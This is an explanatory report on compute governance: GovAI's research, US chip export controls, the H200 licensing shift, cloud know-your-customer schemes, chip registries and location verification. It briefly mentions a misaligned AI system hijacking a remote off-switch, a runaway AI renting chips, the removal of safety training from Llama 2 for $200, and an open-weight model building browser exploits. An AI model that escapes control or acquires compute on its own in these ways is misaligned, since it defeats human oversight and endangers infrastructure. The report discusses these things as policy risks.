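# GovAI's compute research on chip export controls and international AI governance

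## Why GovAI researchers treat computing power as governable

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a British research organisation that studies how governments and companies might manage advanced artificial intelligence. Several of its researchers work on compute, meaning the computing power developers use to train and run AI models and the chips and data centres that supply it. They reason that a government needs something it can control in order to influence AI, and that chips are easier to control than data, software or people. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Whether national restrictions like these could grow into an international regime depends first on whether the researchers are right that chips are easier to control.

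The fullest statement of that claim is in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024). Nineteen people wrote it. Five were affiliated with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, four with GovAI and four with Cambridge; the others worked at places such as Oxford, Toronto and Montreal. They say on the first page that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim, and later that they differ widely over which of the policies they describe, if any, would be desirable. They describe existing export controls without endorsing them. In GovAI's shorter summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues add that OpenAI's involvement gives readers a healthy reason to suspect a bias towards AI developers.

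GovAI researchers start from the observation that more compute has reliably produced better models. The number of operations used to train notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months from 2010 and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. Cheaper chips explain only part of this growth, since the computation a dollar buys doubled every two years or a little more. The rest came from developers spending more money on more chips. They were motivated by scaling laws, the finding that a model's error on its training task falls smoothly and predictably as compute, data and model size rise.

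### Four properties

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute has four features that make it governable.

The facilities used to train frontier models are hard to hide because they are so large. Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, takes thousands of AI chips (high-end data-centre processors made for AI) working together. One cluster at Amazon's cloud business had 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips, it would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Buildings like that need permits and power connections, and satellites can photograph them. The researchers concede that an owner could hide one underground or inside a factory, and that finding the building does not reveal what runs inside it, since most large data centres hold general-purpose machines.

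Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting the network. Published ideas are harder to restrict. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Computing power is quantifiable, unlike talent, because a regulator can count chips and multiply by their speed. By the paper's figures, an H100 performs up to 990 trillion operations a second, and a training run achieves perhaps 30% of that. Twenty thousand H100s would then need about 195 days to reach 10^26 operations, the point at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has had, and for how long, can therefore calculate the most computing power it could have used in a training run.

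Supply chain concentration strengthens the other three properties because a government has few companies to deal with. The paper's figures are now historical. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, held about 90% of the contract market for chips at 10 nanometres and below in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC relied on for its most advanced chips. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the processors most used for AI, according to counts from 2021 and 2023.

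Chip design looks less like a monopoly in 2026. The Nvidia figure leaves out Google's TPUs, which are AI chips but not GPUs. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, that Broadcom doubled its shipments of TPU computing power in a single quarter of 2026. But a rival to Nvidia still needs a factory that can make its chips, so having more designers does not remove the manufacturing bottleneck. AI chips are also geographically concentrated, with about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 going to the United States and about 10% to China.

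Sastry and colleagues rate compute against the other inputs to AI, and against the finished model:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

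These ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements. In the last column, concentration is "high" because few organisations can make a frontier model. Excludability is "medium", but only as long as the developer keeps the model to itself.

### What governments could do with it

Sastry and colleagues want rules on how AI is developed as well as how it is used. They think that concentrating on use, as regulators do in most industries, would be too late for the worst risks from AI. A single copy of a model runs on relatively few chips, so regulators would struggle to find every copy, and a thief could run a stolen model out of their reach, whereas training requires a great many chips in one place. Sastry and colleagues describe three capacities that compute could give a government.

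Visibility is the ability to see who develops and uses advanced AI. Heim and colleagues explain that a data-centre operator can often tell whether a cluster is training a model or serving customers without looking at anyone's data, because serving customers needs constant internet traffic, while training typically reads data stored on site. Customer checks by cloud companies and a registry of chips are more formal ways to gain visibility.

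Allocation is the ability to influence who gets compute. The US and British governments, for instance, have set up public AI research resources to give academics computing time they could not otherwise afford.

Enforcement is the ability to ensure that people follow rules. One proposal is a chip that can exchange data at high speed with only a fixed number of other chips. Buyers could use such chips for small jobs but could not efficiently connect thousands of them for a frontier training run. No such chip existed in 2024, and Sastry and colleagues call enforcement through hardware highly speculative.

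The rules would target data-centre AI chips, which by the paper's estimate made up less than 1% of the high-end chips (7 nanometres or below) produced in 2022, and about 1 in 400,000 of all chips. Phones, laptops and games consoles would be exempt, which is the authors' main answer to the worry that governing compute means watching everyone's computers. They do not guarantee that this distinction will last, because a developer could in principle link many gaming chips together and accept the loss of efficiency.

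### Does advanced AI still need that much compute?

The argument for governing compute depends on the premise that the AI worth worrying about takes a great deal of compute to make. But the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls every year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The trend continues at the frontier. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, built Kimi K3 with a new way of connecting a network's layers. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, this design matched the standard one in experiments with 20% less training compute.

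The best-known reply comes from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They write the performance *p* that a developer gets from an investment of *i* dollars as

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

where *f*ₕ converts dollars into operations and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Hardware improvements raise *f*ₕ over time and better algorithms raise *f*ₐ. Hold *p* fixed, and the investment it requires falls, so more people can afford it: the access effect. Hold *i* fixed, and performance rises: the performance effect. (They adapted both from Tucker and colleagues, in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), where the scarce input was data.) The big spender benefits from every improvement too. So last year's capability spreads while the biggest spenders move on to the next one, and a government that watches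 those few spenders will see new dangers where they first appear.

Pilz and colleagues note that this fails if performance has a ceiling, because the leaders reach it and everyone else catches up, as happened long ago with software that reads handwritten digits. They also accept a harder problem, which is that some dangers depend on an absolute level of ability. A model strong enough to help someone build a weapon is still dangerous when the leading company has a stronger one. In such cases the lead only delays the danger, so they claim only that oversight of large compute users addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". There is now evidence on how long that time might be.

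Demand for compute at the frontier has held up. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six. Spending has also risen. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, though that money also pays for serving customers. Less is known about the newest training runs, and the largest with a public estimate is still xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

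The computing power used in frontier training runs also cannot keep growing fivefold a year indefinitely. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so frontier runs would take an ever larger share of the supply. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements do little or nothing in small training runs and help more as the runs get larger, which favours developers that can afford large runs.

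The best test of the delay is open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters (the "weights") for anyone to download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out a month earlier, because the gap grows daily until somebody releases a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap longer.

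Other measures give different estimates of how far open models trail the leading ones. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. An earlier analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which suggests that public tests overstate open models' abilities. No measure puts open models ahead, so Pilz and colleagues were right that the leaders would keep their lead, but these two analyses put it at only four to ten months.

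The lead is also smaller than the difference in compute would suggest. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, and that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, with 6.6 × 10^25. The two models score 148 and 150 on Epoch's capability index, a difference well within the margin of error. So Moonshot roughly matched GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute. Pilz and colleagues cite a rate of algorithmic progress for image recognition that halved the compute needed every nine months. At that rate, a saving this large should take more than two and a half years. The mismatch is even greater for Grok 4, which scores 147 but used more than eighty times as much compute as Kimi K2.5.

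These comparisons are imperfect because Epoch labels its GPT-5 and Grok 4 figures speculative, benchmarks may favour open models, and a count of training operations leaves out earlier experiments, which also use chips. They still weaken the case for using training compute as a stand-in for capability, but they do less to weaken the idea that a developer needs a lot of compute to be first.

Decentralised training threatens detectability more than it threatens the premise. If a developer can split a training run across many sites, no single site has to stand out. This has begun in a limited way. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters. Those are some of the world's largest computing operations and are easy enough to find. But the 2023 executive order defined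 a reportable cluster as one housed in a single data centre, and a definition like that could miss a run spread over several smaller ones. Training over thousands of scattered home computers would defeat inspectors, but it was technically infeasible when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

GovAI researchers acknowledge that they have no answer to the problem of small specialised models. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level after fewer than 10^23 training operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A similar model that helped to design pathogens would fall below any limit set for frontier systems. The executive order tried to address this by setting a lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and colleagues point out that rules at this level also catch harmless models of the same size.

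Releasing a model's weights does the most damage, because others can then use the model without paying to train it. Serving millions of users still takes a large data centre, but a criminal does not need to operate at that scale. Safety training offers little protection once the weights are out. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed it from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one GPU. By 2026 the capabilities at stake were more serious. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes an offline experiment in which the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 used security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Bogaart and colleagues add that the same approach did not work on Chrome.

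Chip controls cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, but oversight of the largest developers can provide warning. According to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, GLM 5.3 matched the hacking skills that the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. A government watching the closed models would have had about that long to get browser makers to deliver their fixes faster.

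## What export controls do and what they cost

The US controls on chip sales to China have been in place for four years, long enough to test whether a government can use compute as a policy tool. An export control is a law that requires companies to get a government licence before sending listed goods or technology to certain countries or users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, issues the licences for AI chips and writes and enforces the rules.

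### The rules of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022, BIS stopped Chinese organisations from buying the chips most useful for AI. It also restricted the advanced machines and software needed to make them, since China could otherwise have replaced the lost imports with its own products. The chip ban gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Chinese makers, but the restrictions on machines and software make it hard for those makers to supply them.

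BIS revised the rules on 17 October 2023. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), suppliers have needed a licence since 17 November 2023 to send AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going, including to a data centre in Germany. The requirement also covers companies from Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. BIS reviewed applications to sell to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it expected to refuse unless the applicant persuaded it otherwise.

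BIS exempted consumer products such as gaming chips. Sastry and colleagues explain that the exemption was meant to keep the controls on data-centre compute from interfering with other uses of computing hardware. The White House called its approach "small yard, high fence", meaning tight controls on a few things.

### Why the controls fall on users

Sastry and colleagues cite the controls as evidence that governments already practise compute governance, without suggesting "that what is being done is wise or effective". They classify the controls mainly as a form of allocation called "negative redistribution", which means making it harder for particular countries to acquire compute. A government might do this because a country is a rival or because it fails to regulate AI. The US controls deny chips to China because of who the buyer is, so China could not get them lifted by adopting better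 AI rules.

The authors' main criticism is that export controls are a blunt way to prevent harm. Governments cannot reliably monitor what a buyer does with a chip, so they block whole countries and companies they consider too risky. A Chinese laboratory working on new medicines loses access along with one working on weapons, even if the medicines would have helped Americans too. Chip companies in democracies lose revenue, and researchers from certain backgrounds may feel personally targeted. The controls also raise tensions between states, and China has retaliated with its own export controls on raw materials for chipmaking.

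Export controls also give companies that cannot buy the best chips an incentive to smuggle them, make do with larger numbers of weaker ones, or rent computing time from someone else. In the longer run, these companies can help build a supply chain with no American involvement, known as decoupling. Sastry and colleagues think this would be "incredibly challenging" but possible over time. Decoupling is the most serious drawback for anyone who hopes to govern AI through compute, because a government can exclude buyers only while they have no other supplier.

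One speculative alternative is to put the licence on the chip itself. A small extra processor would hold a digital certificate cryptographically signed by the regulator. The regulator would renew the certificate periodically, the chipmaker could handle the administration, and firmware updates could change the permitted uses. If the certificate expired or was not genuine, the chip would slow down or stop working. Because the control would stay with the chip, regulators could focus less on who owned it and more on how it was used. The US government has shown some interest, asking the public in its revised controls for technical ways to stop buyers from combining enough exported chips to train dangerous models.

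A remote off switch is a security risk. Sastry and colleagues warn that hackers, or even a misaligned AI system acting on its own, could use it to disable computing infrastructure, causing large financial losses or endangering people. They also worry about privacy and about governments abusing the power. Nobody has shown that the mechanism would withstand attack, and Sastry and colleagues think it may be justified only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high. Chips also can't be used to distinguish beneficial AI from harmful AI. A licence could restrict the size of a training run, for example, but size is only a rough guide to danger.

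On-chip licences might spare harmless users, but they would probably do less to prevent decoupling. A country that filled its data centres with such chips would give a foreign regulator the power to turn them off, which is a reason to want domestic chips even when imports are available.

### From presumed denial to case-by-case review

In practice, the United States loosened its controls more simply, by letting China buy chips a step below the best. President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China, and BIS set out the details in January in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). For qualifying chips, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

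A chip qualifies if its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second and its "total processing performance" is below 21,000. The second measure multiplies the trillions of operations that a chip can perform each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100, at 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, scores 15,840. BIS set the limits high enough to admit the H200 and the MI325X, a comparable chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD. Exporters must certify, among other things, that:

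- sales to China will not delay American orders for advanced chips or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers;
- China and Macau will receive no more than 50% of the computing power that the same product has supplied to customers in the United States;
- no military, intelligence or weapons-related user will get the chips or remote access to them;
- the buyer screens its own customers, and the exporter has listed any remote users from China, Macau and six other countries, including Russia and Iran;
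- an independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment, in the United States, before it leaves.

The 50% cap counts everything shipped from the product's launch to the date of the application. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to American customers by then, it could send at most 500,000 to China and Macau. Because the cap applies to each product separately and grows with American sales, it does not set a fixed ceiling on how much computing power China can buy.

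Most of these conditions protect American supply or keep chips away from foreign armed forces. None requires a buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities. The condition closest to a rule about AI development applies to buyers that rent out the chips. Without BIS's approval, they and their customers may not share the weights of a model trained on those chips with anyone not named in the application. Read literally, that would stop a customer from publishing an open-weight model trained on rented H200s.

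The change was unpopular in Congress. At a hearing covered in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), lawmakers and expert witnesses doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but they all warned that wider access to American chips could greatly strengthen China's military and AI industry.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for more powerful chips, for chips re-exported from other countries, and for Chinese-owned firms outside China. But exporters were unsure whether they still needed a licence to supply those firms, because BIS had moved the 2023 licence requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025, and then announced that it would not enforce the scheme. The Government Accountability Office added to the confusion on 12 May 2026 by finding that the announcement was itself a rule,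 which could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*).

On 31 May, BIS confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied. In June it explained in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the requirement covers products containing the chips. "Bona fide" data-centre operators could, until further notice, keep using the chips they had, although Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that BIS did not define "bona fide". That November, BIS issued a rule on a separate problem, Chinese firms renting chips from foreign owners, as described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

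### What happened to the H200s

Companies applied to ship more than 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,000, according to congressional committee figures reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Of these, 272,000 were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, which the Pentagon lists as companies with alleged military backing. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said the approvals called into question whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. The department replied that the January rule had added significant security requirements for applicants.

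Far fewer chips arrived. A Commerce official testified in July that there had been "very few" shipments. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries under China's own import licences came in August, and that each buyer had to keep most of the chips allowed by its US licence outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

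By late 2026 the Chinese government was keeping H200s out of China to reduce the country's dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies had asked for the chips. Sastry and colleagues had feared this reaction, although it came after the United States had relaxed the controls.

### Has denial worked?

There is good evidence that export controls have succeeded if their aim was to leave China with less computing power than the United States. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. The comparison covers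 only two sites and does not show how large the gap would have been without controls. Still, if the controls on chips and chipmaking tools were having an effect, one would expect a shortage of chips.

Two Republican committee chairmen, Rick Crawford and Brian Mast, drew a similar conclusion after a classified briefing. They said in the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026) that the controls had "strengthened America's advantage", but that China was getting around them. Both men want tighter controls, and outsiders cannot check the evidence they saw.

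That diversion could be very large. Analysts at SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip industry, estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, though the estimate is hard to check because it is based partly on private sources. At 10.2 kilowatts for every eight H100s, that is enough power for almost 1.2 million of them. The real number of chips is probably lower because newer chips draw more power, but it may still exceed the 879,000 that BIS approved in six months. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, also find at least $11 billion of suspicious shipments in public trade data for 2026 alone. This figure is less direct because the customs category includes ordinary servers, and they infer from high average prices that many of the machines contain AI chips.

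Diversion on this scale would mean that export controls have raised the price of compute in China and reduced the supply without cutting it off. It also makes it harder to interpret how close Moonshot's open models have come to the leading closed ones. That could mean that Chinese developers have learned to manage with few chips, or that they have more chips than the official figures suggest.

Decoupling is harder to judge because people disagree about what caused it. Some argue that the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking by guaranteeing customers to companies such as Huawei, and in 2023 they pointed to a 7-nanometre chip made in China for Huawei's phones. Sastry and colleagues also cite Paul Scharre, who worried that the United States had acted too early and would have done better to keep China reliant on supply chains that democracies dominate. They attribute to Gregory Allen the opposing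 view that China was working towards independence long before October 2022, so the controls added little to the decoupling.

Beijing's treatment of the H200 fits Allen's account, because a government that only wanted chips would have let its companies buy them. But it does not rule out the first account, since three years of denial may have convinced Beijing that Washington could cut off any supply it came to depend on. In that case, relaxing the controls in 2026 was too late to undo the damage. Both accounts are probably partly true: China already had the ambition, and the controls made it more urgent and gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market.

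That market now exists, and James reports that Chinese-made chips dominate it. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Serving users is less demanding than training a frontier model, so this is evidence of partial independence. Huawei's low output remains the main obstacle to greater independence. Controls on chipmaking tools therefore matter more to the US position than controls on chips, some of which China is now turning down anyway.

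## Customer checks and chip tracking

The controls of October 2022 stopped Chinese companies from buying the best American AI chips, but not from renting them. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) pointed out that a Chinese company could therefore train a model on chips it was not allowed to buy, and that the American cloud company renting them out had no duty to find out who its customer was.

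### The case against a blanket ban

A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have closed the gap by prohibiting cloud access to controlled chips from China and Macau. Egan and Heim opposed this, mainly because they think renting out chips gives the United States more control than selling them. Once a chip is exported, it can't be recovered, and its new owner can combine it with thousands of others and use them for anything. A cloud provider keeps the chips in its own building, meters each customer's use for billing, and can cut a customer off at any time. The government could therefore tolerate small users and restrict only the largest. A ban would also cost American cloud companies business while Chinese customers built their own capacity or rented elsewhere.

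This argument is strongest when the provider is subject to American law, and weaker for a data centre in a third country. It also depends on the provider noticing a dangerous project before it finishes, because cutting off a customer ends its access to the chips but does not recover a model it has already trained and downloaded.

### A know-your-customer scheme

Egan and Heim proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme, modelled on banks' checks against money laundering. Compute providers, the companies that rent out AI chips, would have to verify their largest customers' identities, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government.

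The checks would apply above a compute threshold, measured in total operations. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2, which were leading models in 2023. Few developers would have reached that level, and any that did could afford the paperwork, since GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train. Providers would keep a running total for each customer, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold so that the checks could begin in time. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers use far less compute than a frontier developer, and anyone who wants thousands of chips usually has to negotiate for them in advance.

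A customer would have to supply proof of incorporation, the names of its directors, and details of its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately control the company or own at least 25% of it). The provider would check these against government registries and ask how the customer planned to use the chips and whether it would sublet them. Egan and Heim add that requiring a real legal entity behind each account would make it harder for a runaway AI system to rent chips.

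The government would define the high-risk profiles that providers had to report. Examples include a company on the Entity List (the US register of foreign organisations subject to special licensing), money from an unclear source, and a request for far more compute than today's leading models need. A report would not automatically lead to a refusal. Egan and Heim recommended only one new prohibition, on supplying above-threshold compute to Entity List companies without a licence. They wanted officials to learn how Chinese companies were using American compute before restricting anyone else.

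Officials would also review the threshold regularly, lowering it if developers learned to do more with less compute and raising it if society became better at handling the risks. Moonshot roughly matched GPT-5 with far less compute, which shows how a threshold that captured every leading model one year could miss an equally capable model the next.

US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules for banks between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply only after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Egan and Heim therefore want regulators to impose substantial penalties for deliberate violations. They also suggest rewards for whistleblowers and a power to order providers to pause or end a customer's access.

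Bank customers also learned to evade the rules. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so people split larger sums across days and accounts, a practice called structuring that Congress later made a crime. An AI developer could likewise split a project among several cloud companies, keeping its use of each well below the threshold. To catch this, the companies would have to compare customer lists, which antitrust law may restrict. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the others. This method alone would not link two shell companies with the same hidden owner. They hoped a new federal rule on disclosing company ownership would help, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025.

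### Counting operations from chip-hours

The threshold is a number of operations, but providers bill by the chip-hour. The conversion is

chip-hours = *N* / (3,600 × *r* × *u*)

where *N* is the number of operations, *r* is the chip's top speed in operations per second, and *u* is utilisation, the share of that speed the customer actually achieves. Take the threshold of 10^26 operations from the 2023 executive order and an H100, with a top speed of 990 trillion operations a second. At 30% utilisation, the customer needs about 94 million chip-hours, which cost $524 million at $5.60 an hour. Sastry and colleagues put the cost at about $100 million in a footnote, but for 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth as many.

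| Utilisation | H100 chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Cost at $5.60 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94 million | $524 million |
| 60% | 47 million | $262 million |
| 100% (theoretical limit) | 28 million | $157 million |

Utilisation depends on how well the customer's software keeps the chips busy, so a provider that sees only chip-hours has to estimate it. Suppose the provider assumes 30% and the customer achieves 60%. The provider's first warning, set at 50% of the threshold, comes at 47 million chip-hours, when the customer has already reached the full threshold of 10^26 operations. By the time the provider thinks the customer has reached the threshold, the customer has used twice that many operations.

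A cautious regulator could tell providers to assume 100% utilisation, but a customer with 30% utilisation would then face checks after only 3 × 10^25 operations. The regulator would also have to specify a number format, because an H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Egan and Heim note that a developer may use two to four times as much compute on the whole project as on the final training run, so a customer could cross the threshold without training a model that large. Chip-hours are therefore good enough for deciding which customers to question, but they are a poor basis for automatic penalties.

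In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) develop the idea further, proposing that compute providers secure their infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers are doing, and enforce rules by withdrawing access. They argue that providers already have most of the information they need to estimate a customer's compute use and recognise a training run. But providers would learn little about what the model was for, and some sell "confidential computing" services designed to prevent them from seeing what customers are running.

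### A registry of chips

Customer checks do not work on developers that own their data centres, because no outside provider can report them. Egan and Heim suggest that large companies could keep equivalent records of their own use, but the government would then have to trust the companies' records. A chip registry, which would list who holds each AI chip and every transfer of it, would give officials something to compare with those records.

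Sastry and colleagues describe a version of chip tracking in which each chip has a unique identifier, sellers and owners report transfers to a ledger, and auditors check that the chips are at their recorded locations. Auditors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 2% of a company's chips are missing, an auditor who looks for 150 chips picked at random from the ledger has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 0.95). This works only if the identifiers are hard to copy or remove, because otherwise a smuggler could ship a chip and leave its identifier behind.

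Suppose a Malaysian cloud company buys 20,000 H100s and rents them all to a Chinese developer. The company's registry entry would be accurate but wouldn't name the developer, who would appear only in the customer records. If the company then secretly sold 2,000 of the chips to a smuggler, KYC checks on its customers might find nothing wrong, but an auditor with the registry could discover that the chips were missing. Officials need both systems to know who has the chips and who is using them.

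A complete registry would also be worth stealing, because a competitor could use it to work out a company's plans from its purchases, and a foreign intelligence service could learn where a country keeps its most valuable computers. Exempting consumer chips would not protect the companies in the registry from this. A new registry would not automatically cover chips sold before it began, including the large number that smugglers may already have taken to China.

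### Checking locations and workloads

Audits are slow and require access to buildings abroad, so some American lawmakers want to use the chips themselves to help verify their location. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require AI chips to have a location verification mechanism before they can be exported. It would also require exporters to tell BIS if they learn that a chip has been diverted.

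The most promising method of checking a chip's location is to time its replies to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. No signal travels faster than 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China, whose nearest point is about 2,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up, so cheating can only make the chip seem farther away.

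Location checks look closer to practical use than other hardware proposals, since they need only a rough position and reveal nothing about the customer's work. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional location software, which smugglers presumably wouldn't install. A compulsory system would be more useful, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could use a cheap computer in Singapore to answer the checks for a chip in Shenzhen. A chip in an approved data centre would also pass regardless of who was renting it.

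Location checks could also discourage buyers. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote-shutdown features in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied building. Location checks are much less intrusive than a remote off switch, but foreign customers may not trust an American assurance that a chip with location checks has no off switch.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check what chips are being used for. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, and the developer would keep a detailed log of its training runs. Inspectors would collect the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and repeat parts of the training to check whether the logged runs had produced them. A fingerprint that didn't match the log could reveal a secret training run. This would give officials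 much better evidence than chip-hours do, but it needs tamper-resistant chips and inspectors with physical access to them. It is still a research proposal, so export rules written today cannot rely on it.

### From Executive Order 14110 to the November 2026 rule

The US government came close to adopting a version of KYC for compute. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. It also required the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that might be useful for cyberattacks. In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that combined these reports with identity checks on foreign customers. Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the proposal left out American developers and required identity checks on small foreign accounts as well as large ones.

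President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule. The proposed rule had a second legal basis, an order on malicious cyber activity that Trump had signed in January 2021 and that Egan and Heim had suggested using. But Commerce does not appear to have finalised the rule since.

BIS took a different route in November 2026, and descriptions of its rule disagree. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, summarises it as restricting sales to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo. BIS's own press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes bringing protections on remote access into line with those on physical shipments, which could suggest that renting out a chip now counts as exporting it. ("Super Intelligence"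 is the Trump administration's official term for AI.)

Neither description quite fits the rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS still regulates the supply of chips, but uses it to influence whom data centres serve. Anyone who exports or re-exports AI chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that gives certain companies a significant volume of computing power. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, including China. The rule applies to such data centres "wherever located".

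In practice, the rule also covers renting out chips. A data centre that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence if it later starts serving Chinese companies on this scale. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will consider applications case by case.

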